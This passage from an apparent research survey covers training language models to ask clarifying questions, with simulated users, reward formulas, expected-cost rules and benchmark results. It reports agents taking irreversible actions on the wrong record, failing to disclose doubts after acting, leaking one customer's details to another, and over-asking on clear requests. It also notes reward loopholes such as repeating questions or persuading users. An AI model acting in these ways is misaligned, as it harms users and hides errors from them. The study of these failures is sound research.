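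The comparison in step 6 reduces the reward for easy guesses. If the hidden detail is a blue sky, nearly all 32 descriptions may mention it even when the model didn't ask about it. That raises the average as much as the individual scores, so a conversation is rewarded only if it recovers more than the model usually does for that request.

*UserRL* (2025), a set of eight practice environments with simulated users, found that scoring the conversation as a whole was more effective than giving each turn a different score. It also found that a supervised stage was essential before reinforcement learning. However, the image study worked without one, probably because its program made the model ask a question at every turn.

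### Keeping the simulated user from giving too much away

A simulated user that volunteers information makes bad questions look good. Deng and colleagues' clarifier, for example, learned to ask cooperative customers whether they had anything to add. The simulated user in the image study therefore has strict instructions:

- Answer only the question, in one or two short sentences.
- If the question covers several things, answer only the most relevant one.
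- If the question is open-ended, reply "Ask me about one specific thing."
- If the complete description doesn't settle the matter, express no preference.

Without the last rule, the simulated user might invent a detail that appears nowhere in the description.

The simulated user that Zhao and colleagues built for AskBench must also answer only the question asked and put its notes in its own words. But its answers can include any number of details, so a model can get all of them in one answer by asking for everything at once.

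Language models don't always follow such instructions, so developers need to check the simulated users' answers. In the image study, a judge read 667 answers to each of the two trained assistants. Answers to the assistant later tested with people contained an average of 1.06 hidden details, and 31% contained two or more despite the rule. Only 1% of the revealed details were ones the question had not asked about.

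The researchers conclude that the assistants earned their scores mostly by asking questions. That seems right, but the questions were fairly broad. Only 18% of the details came from questions about the specific property, such as the colour of a car, while 81% came from questions that named only a topic, such as what the background should include. The model seems to have learned to ask questions just specific enough for the simulated user, which rejected only 5% of them.

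The same Gemini model played the user, scored the training and did the audit, so the audit could miss the model's own mistakes. The researchers also didn't audit the untrained assistant, so it isn't clear how much training changed the questions. A developer could fix both problems by having people label a few hundred answers to the trained assistant and a few hundred to the untrained one.

Another check is to replace the simulated user. Zhao and colleagues had two other models write the user's replies in 50 recorded conversations, and summary measures, such as how well the replies preserved numbers, were much the same.

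### Three scores for the same conversation

Huang and colleagues score each question instead of the finished text. They considered scoring the text, but their texts run to 500 tokens or more, and no reference text contains everything a good answer could include. That score would also give the model little to learn from early in training, when useful questions are rare.

Their evidence-sentence reward splits the hidden information into sentences $\mathcal{H}$. For each question $q$, the simulated user lists the sentences $A(q)$ that it would use to answer:

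$$r(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A(q) \cap \mathcal{H} \neq \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Huang and colleagues want to reward new information, but this formula doesn't compare a question with earlier ones, so a model that asks the same good question five times earns five points. They don't test whether models do this. A simple fix would be to delete each sentence from $\mathcal{H}$ once an answer has used it.

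Zhao and colleagues use a rubric, which here means the list of details missing from the request. The judge scores each turn as follows:

| Turn | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about part of the list | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about the whole list at once | 1.0 |
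| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Asks another question | −2.0 |

Recovered utility, the measure in the image study, looks only at the final result $y$. Number the hidden details from 1 to $k$ and give each an importance weight, $w_1$ to $w_k$. Let $c_1$ be 1 if $y$ passes the check for the first detail and 0 if not, and so on up to $c_k$. Then

$$\text{recovered utility} = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}.$$

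The login request has four hidden details: hashing with bcrypt (weight 0.9), sessions in a database (0.9), tokens that expire after an hour (0.6) and a lockout after three failures (0.4). The weights add up to 2.8. If the model asks about storage and hashing and gets both right, but its tokens last a day and it never locks an account, the recovered utility is $(0.9 + 0.9)/2.8 \approx 0.64$, or 0.5 with equal weights.

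The next table compares the three scores for four short conversations, assuming the code gets a hidden detail right only if the user provided it. The exception is the last row, where the model happens to choose bcrypt. The rubric column leaves out the score for the last turn.

| Questions asked | Evidence-sentence reward | Rubric reward | Recovered utility, weighted | Recovered utility, equal weights |
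|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Storage, then storage again | 2 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Storage, then hashing | 2 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Expiry, then lockout | 2 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| None | 0 | −2.0 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Both rewards for questions give a repeated question the same score as a new one, whereas recovered utility counts each detail only once. The weighted version also favours asking about storage and hashing over expiry and lockout. But the image study used equal weights in training, so its reward didn't directly favour questions about the most important details.

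If the researchers applied the rubric reward exactly as written, it also deducts two points for answering before the last turn even when nothing is missing. A model that got the whole list with its first question would lose two points by answering straight away, and could earn another point by asking the same question again.

### Results from rewarding questions

Huang and colleagues' reward raised the average score of Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.50 to 0.65. The score is the share of a hidden checklist that the finished text covers, and GPT-4o again wrote every text. The results varied by field:

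| Who asked the questions | Social science | Technology | Humanities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, trained on the reward | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The improvement was large in social science and the humanities but small in technology. The trained model's questions kept improving the texts up to the fifth question, whereas GPT-4o's stopped helping after about the third. So the trained model probably wasn't just repeating itself, even though its reward would have allowed that.

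Three annotators with graduate-level backgrounds also compared the trained model with o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time. For outlines of the final text, the figures were 50% and 22%. But the annotators were told to favour questions that would inspire people in a brainstorming session, which is a different goal from finding out what a user wants.

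For the primary-school maths plan, the trained model asked how it could structure the lessons to build on existing knowledge while using varied teaching methods. The simulated user could answer from the hidden procedure, but a real teacher might reply that working this out was the model's job.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on their rubric reward and tested it on 400 requests with missing details. Each conversation had at most three turns, and the last had to be an answer. All figures are percentages:

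| Model | Right answer | Obtained every missing detail before answering | Asked an unnecessary question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.2 | 21.4 | 0.3 |
| A prompt that asks for expert-style questions first | 49.1 | 50.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 42.5 | 57.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rubric reward | 61.5 | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

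The trained model obtained all the missing details more than three times as often as before training and seldom asked for more than it needed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, usually answered without all the details but were right about half the time. Some of the removed details were therefore easy to guess or made no difference.

A second model, trained to correct false claims, corrected all of them before answering in 89% of cases, up from 19%. But it asked an unnecessary question in 46% of cases and got only 55% of the answers right. The model trained on missing details got 63% right on the same questions, without any training on false claims.

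The model trained on missing details also asked questions about some clear requests. On IN3, a collection of instructions for AI agents, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, but the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. All the published percentages for clear requests are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight such requests, and the drop may come from just three of them. Still, the training would be expected to cause such a drop, because every training request had something missing and the reward penalized early answers.

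Some of the accuracy gain on incomplete requests may have a cause other than learning to ask questions, because accuracy also rose on complete ones. On complete questions from MedQA, a medical exam, the model trained on missing details went from 65% to 94%, and the model trained on false claims reached 99%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning to ask questions can't easily explain why a small model improved so much when nothing was missing. It may have learned medicine from the training questions, or some of the test questions may have closely resembled them. The judge may also have been too lenient, though two other judges agreed with it on 98% of the final answers in a sample of 50 conversations.

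The share of conversations in which the model obtained every missing detail is better evidence that it learned to ask, but this measure also depends on a judge. On turns before the last, the judge decides which details a question asked about, and this part of the score rewards questions. Different judges gave exactly the same verdict on these turns only 60–80% of the time.

### Results from rewarding the final result

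In the image study, training raised the share of hidden details that appeared in the final description from 27.7% to 78.2% when a patient simulated user answered one question per hidden detail. The table gives the results on 78 new requests, in percent. Some figures come from adding up differences reported in the study.

| Assistant | No questions allowed | One per detail, patient user | One per detail, impatient user | Decides when to stop, patient user | Decides when to stop, impatient user |
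|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 15 | 28 | 28 | 12 | 13 |
| Trained with patient users | 14 | 78 | 69 | 70 | 62 |
| Trained with impatient users | 18 | 76 | 66 | 63 | 58 |

Training hardly changed what each assistant could guess (first column of results), so the improvement came from the conversation, not from better guesses about what people usually want. The descriptions also became more similar to the reference photographs, as did the images that a separate model made from them.

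With one question per hidden detail, the trained assistants' questions were about 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the answers were 7 to 10 words longer. The whole conversation grew by roughly 190 to 370 words. The longer questions probably helped the trained assistants recover more details, since a longer question can ask about more things.

The researchers also compared conversations in which the assistant decided when to stop, adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and descriptions. The advantage of training shrank to between 6 and 17 points, and one of the four comparisons was no longer statistically significant. This adjustment may understate the advantage, because a good question often gets a longer answer, but part of the gain clearly came with more reading and writing for the user.

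### Stopping too early, and impatient users

When the assistants could decide for themselves when to stop asking questions, they stopped too soon. Each request had about 8.6 hidden details on average, and the assistants could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. With a patient user, the assistant trained on patient users asked 1.9 fewer questions than the number of hidden details, and its recovery fell from 78% to 70%. The one trained on impatient users asked 4.8 fewer, and its recovery fell from 76% to 63%.

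This isn't surprising, because training never included the decision to stop. The program made the model ask one question per hidden detail and then write the description. Only the test used a separate prompt for deciding whether to continue. The untrained model did even worse, because it rarely asked anything when it had the choice and recovered about as little as when it couldn't ask at all.

For the impatient users, the researchers drew a random number of answers $p$ that the user would give before demanding the result. If $B$ is the largest possible number of questions, then

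$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}.$$

With a limit of four questions, the user gives up after one answer 12.5% of the time and answers all four 35% of the time. The average is about 2.9 answers.

The researchers expected a model trained on impatient users to ask its most valuable questions first. But when the test users were also impatient, it recovered 66% of the details, compared with 69% for the model trained on patient users. One possible reason is that the reward counted every detail equally. If a blue sky earns the same reward as the picture on a sign, the model has little reason to ask about one before the other. The users also stopped at random, so a good question didn't make them more willing to continue.

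### The test with 76 people

The researchers then ran a preregistered study, whose plan they had recorded beforehand, to compare the untrained assistant with the one trained on patient users. They departed from the plan by relaxing a rule for excluding participants who took too long, which affected three people.

The study had 76 participants, who each completed three sessions with each of the two assistants, for a total of 456 sessions. In each session, the participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for an image that matched it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. An image model drew the picture once, at the end. Participants did not see the descriptions the assistants wrote.

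| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the final description or image came to the original than the participant's first request did. Similarity is computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or an image. An identical copy would score 1.

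People answered about two fewer questions with the trained assistant and got closer matches. They also finished sooner, but only because they answered fewer questions. For the same number of questions, the two assistants took about the same time.

After adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions, the advantage for images was 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.024). This difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and the participants didn't rate the images, so it is unclear whether people would notice it. The researchers acknowledge that higher similarity doesn't prove greater satisfaction. Similarity between the final description and the photograph fell with both assistants, though less with the trained one.

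The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. When they answered one or none, the two assistants did about equally well, which is further evidence that the advantage came from the questions.

The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, which would explain why participants stopped sooner with the assistant that asked better questions. They suggest building this behavior into future simulated users, which could decide whether to continue based on how much important information is still missing.

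The longer questions could also have discouraged people. If that was the main reason they stopped, the benefit of better questions still outweighed the harm.

### Users who don't know what they want yet

The simulated users described so far know exactly what they want and only have to say it. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built one that discovers what it wants during the conversation. Its wishes form a tree that runs from general to specific. For a poem, one branch might go from an animal to a pet to a cat. At the start, the simulated user knows only some of the most general wishes. It can't ask for a cat until the conversation has led it to that wish.

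A wish becomes "discovered" when the model asks directly about it or shows a draft that satisfies it. Near misses count toward a threshold that the program sets at random between 0 and 1. For example, if the user wants a poem about a cat, a poem about a dog adds 0.25. Passing the threshold moves the wish one step, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. While a wish is emerging, the user can only hint at it, perhaps by asking for a smaller animal.

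The reward for each reply is the number of newly discovered wishes, minus up to one point if the reply is too long. Under these rules, the open question "What kind of pet?" gets no reward, because the user doesn't know yet. Showing three short openings with different pets may work.

Kim and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on simulated conversations, using combinations of supervised training, preference optimisation and GRPO. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen got a discovery score of 45.2, compared with 39.0 for a version that was only prompted to help, and it wrote about a third less text. The score excludes wishes that all or none of the models uncovered. In technical writing, the best version of Llama scored 49.0 and the untrained version 49.1. Kim and colleagues suggest that their model varied features that news articles share, when it should have kept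 them fixed.

The more successful models alternated between offering options and working on a single draft. Untrained Qwen almost always revised a single draft. After supervised training alone, it overcorrected and often offered options turn after turn.

CollabLLM, which Wu, Galley and colleagues had trained with users who know their goal, scored 37.3 in creative writing, slightly below untrained Llama's 38.2. It mostly asked questions that the test's simulated users couldn't answer. This is partly because of how Kim and colleagues built the test. A real person asked "What tone do you want?" may think of an answer on the spot, but their simulated users can't.

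Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained Qwen, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained one and 72% for the prompted one. These percentages are consistent with groups of 25, which would mean the trained and untrained models differed by one person. The trained model's users were already more satisfied after three turns, which is better evidence of a benefit. Some wrote that the model seemed to anticipate what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming.

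People reversed an earlier preference in only four of the 75 conversations, which supports the assumption that wishes mostly become more specific as people work. However, the simulated user's tree is fixed from the start, so a model can only uncover wishes that are already there. With real people, the options a model offers may shape what they want, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. If a developer measured "discovered" wishes in real conversations and rewarded them, the model could earn reward by persuading people to want new things.

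For the login request, this approach would mean describing the consequences of each option instead of asking for a technical choice, so that someone who has never thought about session storage can still decide. The model could explain that one version is quicker to set up but logs everybody out when the server restarts, while the other keeps people logged in but needs a database.

### Do the gains carry over to people?

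The image study is the strongest evidence here that they do. The participants wrote their own requests, stopped when they liked and tried both assistants. CollabLLM's earlier study with 201 people also supports this. *UserRL* reports that its models worked well with other simulated users and, in some evaluations, with real ones. But the image study's researchers call that human test preliminary, with only five participants and a simplified procedure that could leak information to the model. Huang and colleagues used annotators to compare outputs, and Zhao and colleagues had no human participants.

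The size of a gain with simulated users is a poor guide to its size with people. The human study could not test the 50-point gain in recovered details, because nobody knew exactly which details the participants had left out. When the assistant could decide when to stop, training made it ask simulated users more questions, whereas the participants answered fewer. Half of the participants' first requests had 74 words or more, longer than many of the simulated ones. The simulated user could always consult the description, but the participants were sometimes unsure. One told the untrained assistant, "Im not sure but maybe the left".

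None of these studies trained a model against simulated users and then tested it with people on requests for things like a login system or a lesson plan, where the user has no photograph to check.

Before training, a developer could test for this problem by putting the same hundred questions from the model to the simulated user and to people who have made similar requests. If the people reply "I don't know" to 30 of them and the simulated user never does, the model will learn to rely on answers it won't get. The developer could then have the simulated user say "I don't know" about as often as people do, and to the same kinds of questions.

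## Choosing between asking, stating the assumption and going ahead

A model that asks good questions still has to learn when a question is worth the user's time. The image assistants in the last section were not trained to make that decision, and they stopped asking too early. A developer can compare asking, stating an assumption and going ahead silently by estimating how much each option would burden the user.

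### A rule based on expected cost

Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong and $L$ the cost of a wrong guess. A question costs $c_q$. A stated assumption costs $c_s$ to read, and the user catches a fraction $r$ of the wrong guesses by reading it. If answers are always reliable and a caught mistake costs nothing more, the expected costs are

$$\text{silence} = pL, \qquad \text{stating} = c_s + (1-r)\,pL, \qquad \text{asking} = c_q.$$

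The model should pick the option with the lowest cost. Take some invented numbers for the login request. A wrong guess costs 30 minutes, a question costs 1 minute, and a stated assumption costs 0.1 minute and catches half of the wrong guesses. The costs in minutes are then:

| Chance that the guess is wrong | Silence | Stating | Asking | Cheapest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20% (session storage) | 6.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | Ask |
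| 2% (token expiry) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | State |
| 0.5% (token length) | 0.15 | 0.175 | 1.0 | Go ahead |

With these numbers, stating the assumption has a lower expected loss than staying silent once $p$ exceeds $c_s/(rL)$, or about 0.7%. Asking has a lower expected loss than stating once $p$ exceeds $(c_q - c_s)/((1-r)L)$, or 6%.

The result depends heavily on $r$. If users catch 90% of wrong guesses, as they might in a two-line answer, stating the assumption remains the best option until $p$ reaches 30%. If they catch 10% or less, stating it is never better than both alternatives. Stating is worth considering only if $r$ is larger than $c_s/c_q$.

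A mistake that the user catches still takes time to fix. If that takes 10 minutes, the threshold for asking drops from 6% to 4.5%. The user may also not know the answer. If 40% of replies don't help, asking about session storage loses $1 + 0.4 \times 6 = 3.4$ minutes on average, so stating the assumption is better.

### When the user can correct the result

Researchers used this kind of reasoning long before they applied it to language models. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes an automated receptionist that chooses its next move by expected utility and uses value of information to decide what to ask. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. At each step, the model asks the most valuable question, and it stops when no question's expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking it.

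Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the possibility that the user corrects a wrong result without being asked anything. Their method, REVOIR, works in three steps:

1. A language model lists several things the user might want and gives each one a weight.
2. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how good the next action would be. It does the same for acting now and then receiving a correction.
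3. It asks only if the estimated value of asking, after subtracting the cost to the user, is higher than that of acting.

Asking a question can be pointless when mistakes are quick to correct. In the login example, suppose the user would notice any mistake immediately and could correct it in half a minute. Going ahead would then waste at most half a minute, so a question that takes a minute could never save time.

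REVOIR needs no training. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. When simulated users could correct answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR often judged that asking a question would not help. Agents that relied on ordinary reasoning were worse at judging this, and they generally asked less at higher reasoning effort.

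These simulated users knew what they wanted and could compare the answer with it. A user may not notice a mistake in "working-but-wrong" code for weeks, so a model shouldn't count on the mistake being easy to correct.

REVOIR also has to simulate answers and score possible actions for each decision. Training can instead teach a model to decide directly.

### CIGAsk's bonus for asking at the right time

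The information-gain reward in CIGAsk scores only the questions that a model asks, so it provides no signal when none of the attempts contains a question. Li and colleagues therefore add a second reward, the asymmetric ambiguity bonus, which depends on whether annotators marked the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Did the model ask? | Bonus |
|---|---|---:|
| Ambiguous | Yes | +0.3 |
| Ambiguous | No | −0.3 |
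| Clear | Yes | −0.3 |
| Clear | No | 0 |

The scoring is asymmetric in the last row, where a model gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly. This prevents it from earning points on the many clear requests just by not raising assumptions.

If a model assigns probability $a$ to a request being ambiguous, asking earns $0.3a - 0.3(1-a)$ on average and answering directly earns $-0.3a$. The bonus therefore also implies a threshold, with asking better when $a$ is above one third. If the last row were also +0.3, the threshold would be one half.

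GRPO weakens this difference because it divides the scores for each request by their standard deviation. If the attempts at a request differ only in whether they ask, a gap of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3 lead to the same advantages. The size of the gap matters only when the answers also differ in quality.

Li and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model without the bonus and with three different sizes of bonus. The results on the financial questions were:

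| Size of bonus | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Difference | F1 of answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.171 | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.736 |
| 0.1 | 0.681 | 0.175 | 0.506 | 0.702 |
| 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.260 | 0.613 | 0.795 |
| 0.5 | 0.789 | 0.188 | 0.601 | 0.703 |

Removing the bonus cut the rate at which the model asked about ambiguous requests from 0.873 to 0.171. It also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed, for example because the model answered its own question. Even a small bonus reversed most of the drop in asking.

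The bonus's effect on the answers is less clear. With a bonus of 0.1 or 0.5, the model asked far more often than without one but gave slightly worse answers. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so it is hard to tell whether 0.3 is the best value or the other two runs were unlucky.

The model with the best answers still asked clarifying questions about 26% of the clear requests. This may be due more to the base model than to the bonus. With the same method, Gemma 2 9B asked about 81% of the ambiguous requests and only 3% of the clear ones. The original model also asked about only 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general-knowledge test sets it hadn't trained on. Some of its clarifying questions were reasonable, such as "Which year are you asking about?" in response to a question about who won an Oscar "this month".

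However, the bonus doesn't depend on how important the ambiguity is. A model gets the same 0.3 for asking about the year of a figure in a table as for asking which customer's account to delete. A developer could scale the bonus with the harm a wrong guess would do, but somebody would have to estimate that harm for each training request.

### Letting the developer set the price of a question

The cost of a question also depends on the situation. A driver using a voice assistant may prefer a short question to a long answer, while somebody at a desk may prefer to read two possible answers and move on. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a single model to adapt to such differences. Its prompt includes a price $\alpha$ for each question and a price $\beta$ for each word of the final answer, and its reward is

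$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words},$$

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. The model can answer directly, ask, or answer several interpretations at once. The last option resembles stating an assumption, except that the user gets the alternative answers too.

One test question asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, without specifying the men's or the women's team. Suppose that a direct answer scores 50 on average, asking first raises this to 90, and giving both answers raises it to 85 but adds 12 words. (These figures are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of the words that all three answers share.)

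| Prices | Answer directly | Ask first | Give both answers | Best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 2$ | 50 | 80 | 61 | Ask |
| $\alpha = 60$, $\beta = 1$ | 50 | 30 | 73 | Give both |
| $\alpha = 60$, $\beta = 5$ | 50 | 30 | 25 | Answer directly |

These penalties follow from the earlier rule. If a completely wrong answer wastes 30 minutes, 100 points of accuracy are worth 30 minutes, so a one-minute question should have a penalty of about 3.3 points.

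Berant and colleagues train the model on a selection of its own practice conversations. Picking the highest-scoring ones would teach the model to guess, because when the simulated user doesn't specify a team, a direct answer about the men's team still gets full marks if that is the team they meant. The researchers instead find the sequence of actions that scores best on average across all interpretations, and train only on conversations that follow it.

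As in the relabelling of preference pairs, though, the average gives a rare interpretation the same weight as a common one, which favours asking.

Models that were prompted with the penalties but not trained on them failed to adjust to them, even when they reasoned about the expected reward first. The trained model did adjust, including to penalties it had not seen in training.

Li and colleagues report that this model asked for clarification on 43% of the ambiguous financial questions and 21% of the clear ones, while CIGAsk did so on 87% of the ambiguous ones. The lower rate isn't necessarily a fault in a model that is penalized for each question it asks, since a version that always took the best sequence of actions in hindsight asked for clarification on only 44% of the ambiguous questions.

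Somebody still has to give the model its penalties for words and questions. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from users' preferences or feedback but leave this for future work. Until then, a developer could set them for each product, with a high penalty per word for a voice assistant and a low penalty per question for an agent about to start an expensive job.

### Using disagreement as a threshold

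CIGAsk needs requests that people have marked as ambiguous or clear. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) produces such labels automatically, on the theory that models will give similar answers to a clear request and different answers to an ambiguous one. Five models answer each request, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. The uncertainty, $E$, is the entropy, in nats, of the groups' shares of the answers.

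The program marks a request as needing clarification when $E$ is at least 0.45. With five models, $E$ is 0 if all of them agree and about 0.50 if four agree and one doesn't. Any other split gives a higher value. The program therefore marks every request on which the five models aren't unanimous.

A single odd answer may reflect a mistake rather than an ambiguity, so another model judges whether the request itself is missing something important. If that judgment conflicts with the signal from the answers, a further model decides, as it did for 52% of the training requests.

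Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 requests with these labels. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each version correctly decided whether to ask. The last row follows from the share of requests in each test set that need clarification.

| Training labels | ClariLM-test | CLAMBER |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained) | 61.4 | 54.9 |
| Disagreement only | 74.6 | 48.6 |
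| Judge only | 73.4 | 51.4 |
| Both, with arbitration | 79.6 | 62.0 |
| Both, followed by GRPO | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Always ask | 61.9 | 50.0 |

On CLAMBER, training on either signal alone left the model close to chance and slightly worse than before training. Combining the signals helped on both sets. On a third set, IN3, the final model was right 87% of the time, but 88% of those requests needed clarification, so always asking would have done just as well.

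Sampling one model repeatedly is cheaper than using five different models, but it missed many incomplete requests. It flagged only 34% of the requests in IN3, while the five models flagged 73%. On CLAMBER, the five models flagged too many requests, 61% when only half needed clarification.

Disagreement also can't reveal an assumption that every model shares. If all five models keep login sessions in memory, $E$ is 0, even if half the users want a database. Yang and colleagues added the judge partly for cases like this, where the models agree even though the request lacks essential information.

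Like information gain, a fixed threshold doesn't account for how much time a mistake would waste. If one model in five disagrees, a developer might estimate $p$ at 20%. When a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes, asking has the lowest expected loss, as in the first table. When it would waste only 3 minutes, asking still takes 1 minute, but the expected loss is 0.6 minutes for silence and 0.4 for stating the assumption. The threshold would trigger a question in both cases. A rule based on value of information can distinguish between them, and Li and colleagues cite work by Suri et al. (2025) that applies such a rule to tool calls with a fixed format.

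### When stating an assumption helps

Stating an assumption lets the user respond to a decision the model has made, whereas a question asked before the work begins is about something that might matter. Wu calls the first kind of information diagnostic and the second hypothetical. A developer who sees that the login code uses MD5 can object without having thought about password hashing beforehand. The cost formulas leave out this advantage.

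AssumptionMiner tries to make such objections easy to act on. The developer changes one assumption in the list, for example from MD5 to bcrypt. The system then gives a language model the old and new assumptions, the linked lines of code, and a little of the surrounding code. The model rewrites that code, and the system puts it back in the file. If an assumption affects several places, the system works from the bottom of the file up so that the line numbers above each edit stay correct.

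Wu reports that this changes less code than regenerating it without targeting the affected lines, so the developer has less to check. But some revisions also require changes elsewhere. For example, if the two-numbers function returns the numbers instead of their positions, any code that uses those positions has to change. Wu acknowledges that the system needs to handle such edits better. The system also often fails to find the lines it needs to change.

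Wen and colleagues' results seem to count against stating assumptions. They compared research agents' answers to incomplete requests with their answers to the complete versions. For three of the four kinds of incomplete request, quality fell more when agents stated an assumption than when they showed no sign of noticing that something was missing. In one example, the researchers replaced the name of the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus" in a question about its trapping nets. DR Tulu said it would interpret the nets in two ways, then wrote partly about structures in mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

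This doesn't show that stating the assumption made the answers worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook mild gaps, which they can fill correctly anyway, and notice the gaps that leave them most uncertain. If so, the requests that led to stated assumptions were harder from the start.

The test also gave nobody a chance to act on the stated assumptions, because a judge scored each report as soon as the agent had finished. In the cost rule, $r$ was therefore zero. A user who read the first lines of the fungus report could have seen the problem and supplied the name, but the agent would then have had to repeat the whole search. An agent would do better to state its main assumptions before it starts searching and give the user a moment to object.

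### Looking the fact up

Sometimes the model can find the missing information without asking the user. For example, before asking where to store login sessions, it can check whether the project already has a database.

The cost rule can also cover checking the project before asking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking delays the user by 0.2 minutes and settles the matter 60% of the time. Checking first and asking only if necessary then delays the user by $0.2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.6$ minutes on average, compared with 1 minute for asking straight away. Checking first is worthwhile whenever its chance of settling the matter is greater than the ratio of its delay to the delay from a question, and that ratio is 20% here.

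A search can establish what sodium hydroxide does to a mineral, but not which mineral the user is interested in. Wen and colleagues argue that research agents need training to distinguish gaps that more searching can fill from those only the user can fill. Examples for the agents to imitate are hard to obtain, because they would have to combine long searches with well-timed questions. An agent may be relying on an assumption if many of the words in its search query came from neither the user nor any retrieved document.

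The distinction matters most before an action that the user can't undo. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for such actions. An agent may act on a claim only if its tools have shown the claim to be true, the user has settled the matter when asked, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while there is still time to undo the action. Unlike the cost rule, this standard applies however unlikely a mistake is. The two often agree, because a very large $L$ makes asking worthwhile even when $p$ is tiny.

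The researchers tested agents on 16 kinds of task, such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". They varied how many records matched the description and what the agent's search returned. The table shows how often agents took the irreversible action, in percent. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
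|---|---:|---:|
| The only matching record | 80 | 96–100 |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 93–100 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| The first of two, and a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 |

The earlier agents could see from the count that a second record existed and could have opened it with one more search, but most did so in fewer than half of their attempts. The newest models always opened it and then never acted. But when the search result contained no sign of a second record, they went ahead almost as often as when there was only one. Training can't fully solve this, because Zhao, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the available lookups return the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent will act without asking equally often in both cases.

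Looking something up can also expose a false presupposition. In other tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the record showed that it contained one item. The 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true did so 28% of the time when it was false, and 67% of the time when the user asked for the deletion without making the claim. The agents seem to have treated the claim as something to check.

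Letting agents act first and tell the user afterwards worked poorly. Thirteen of the earlier agents got a tool that could undo their actions. Twelve of them acted when the search counted a second record, and 11 of those mentioned the doubt in at most half the cases where they acted. An undo tool therefore doesn't help much unless training also rewards the agent for disclosing its assumptions.

In a final test, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated online shop. When the search tool returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A tool that listed both customers reduced this to about 5%, but agents then often revealed one customer's details to the other.

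Asking helped only if the answer could distinguish the two accounts. The two newest models tested in the shop made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that fitted only the right one. The most effective tool returned an account only after the agent supplied the customer's street. It prevented all wrong changes when customers gave their true street, and agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer matched.

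## Measuring whether a surfaced assumption was worth surfacing

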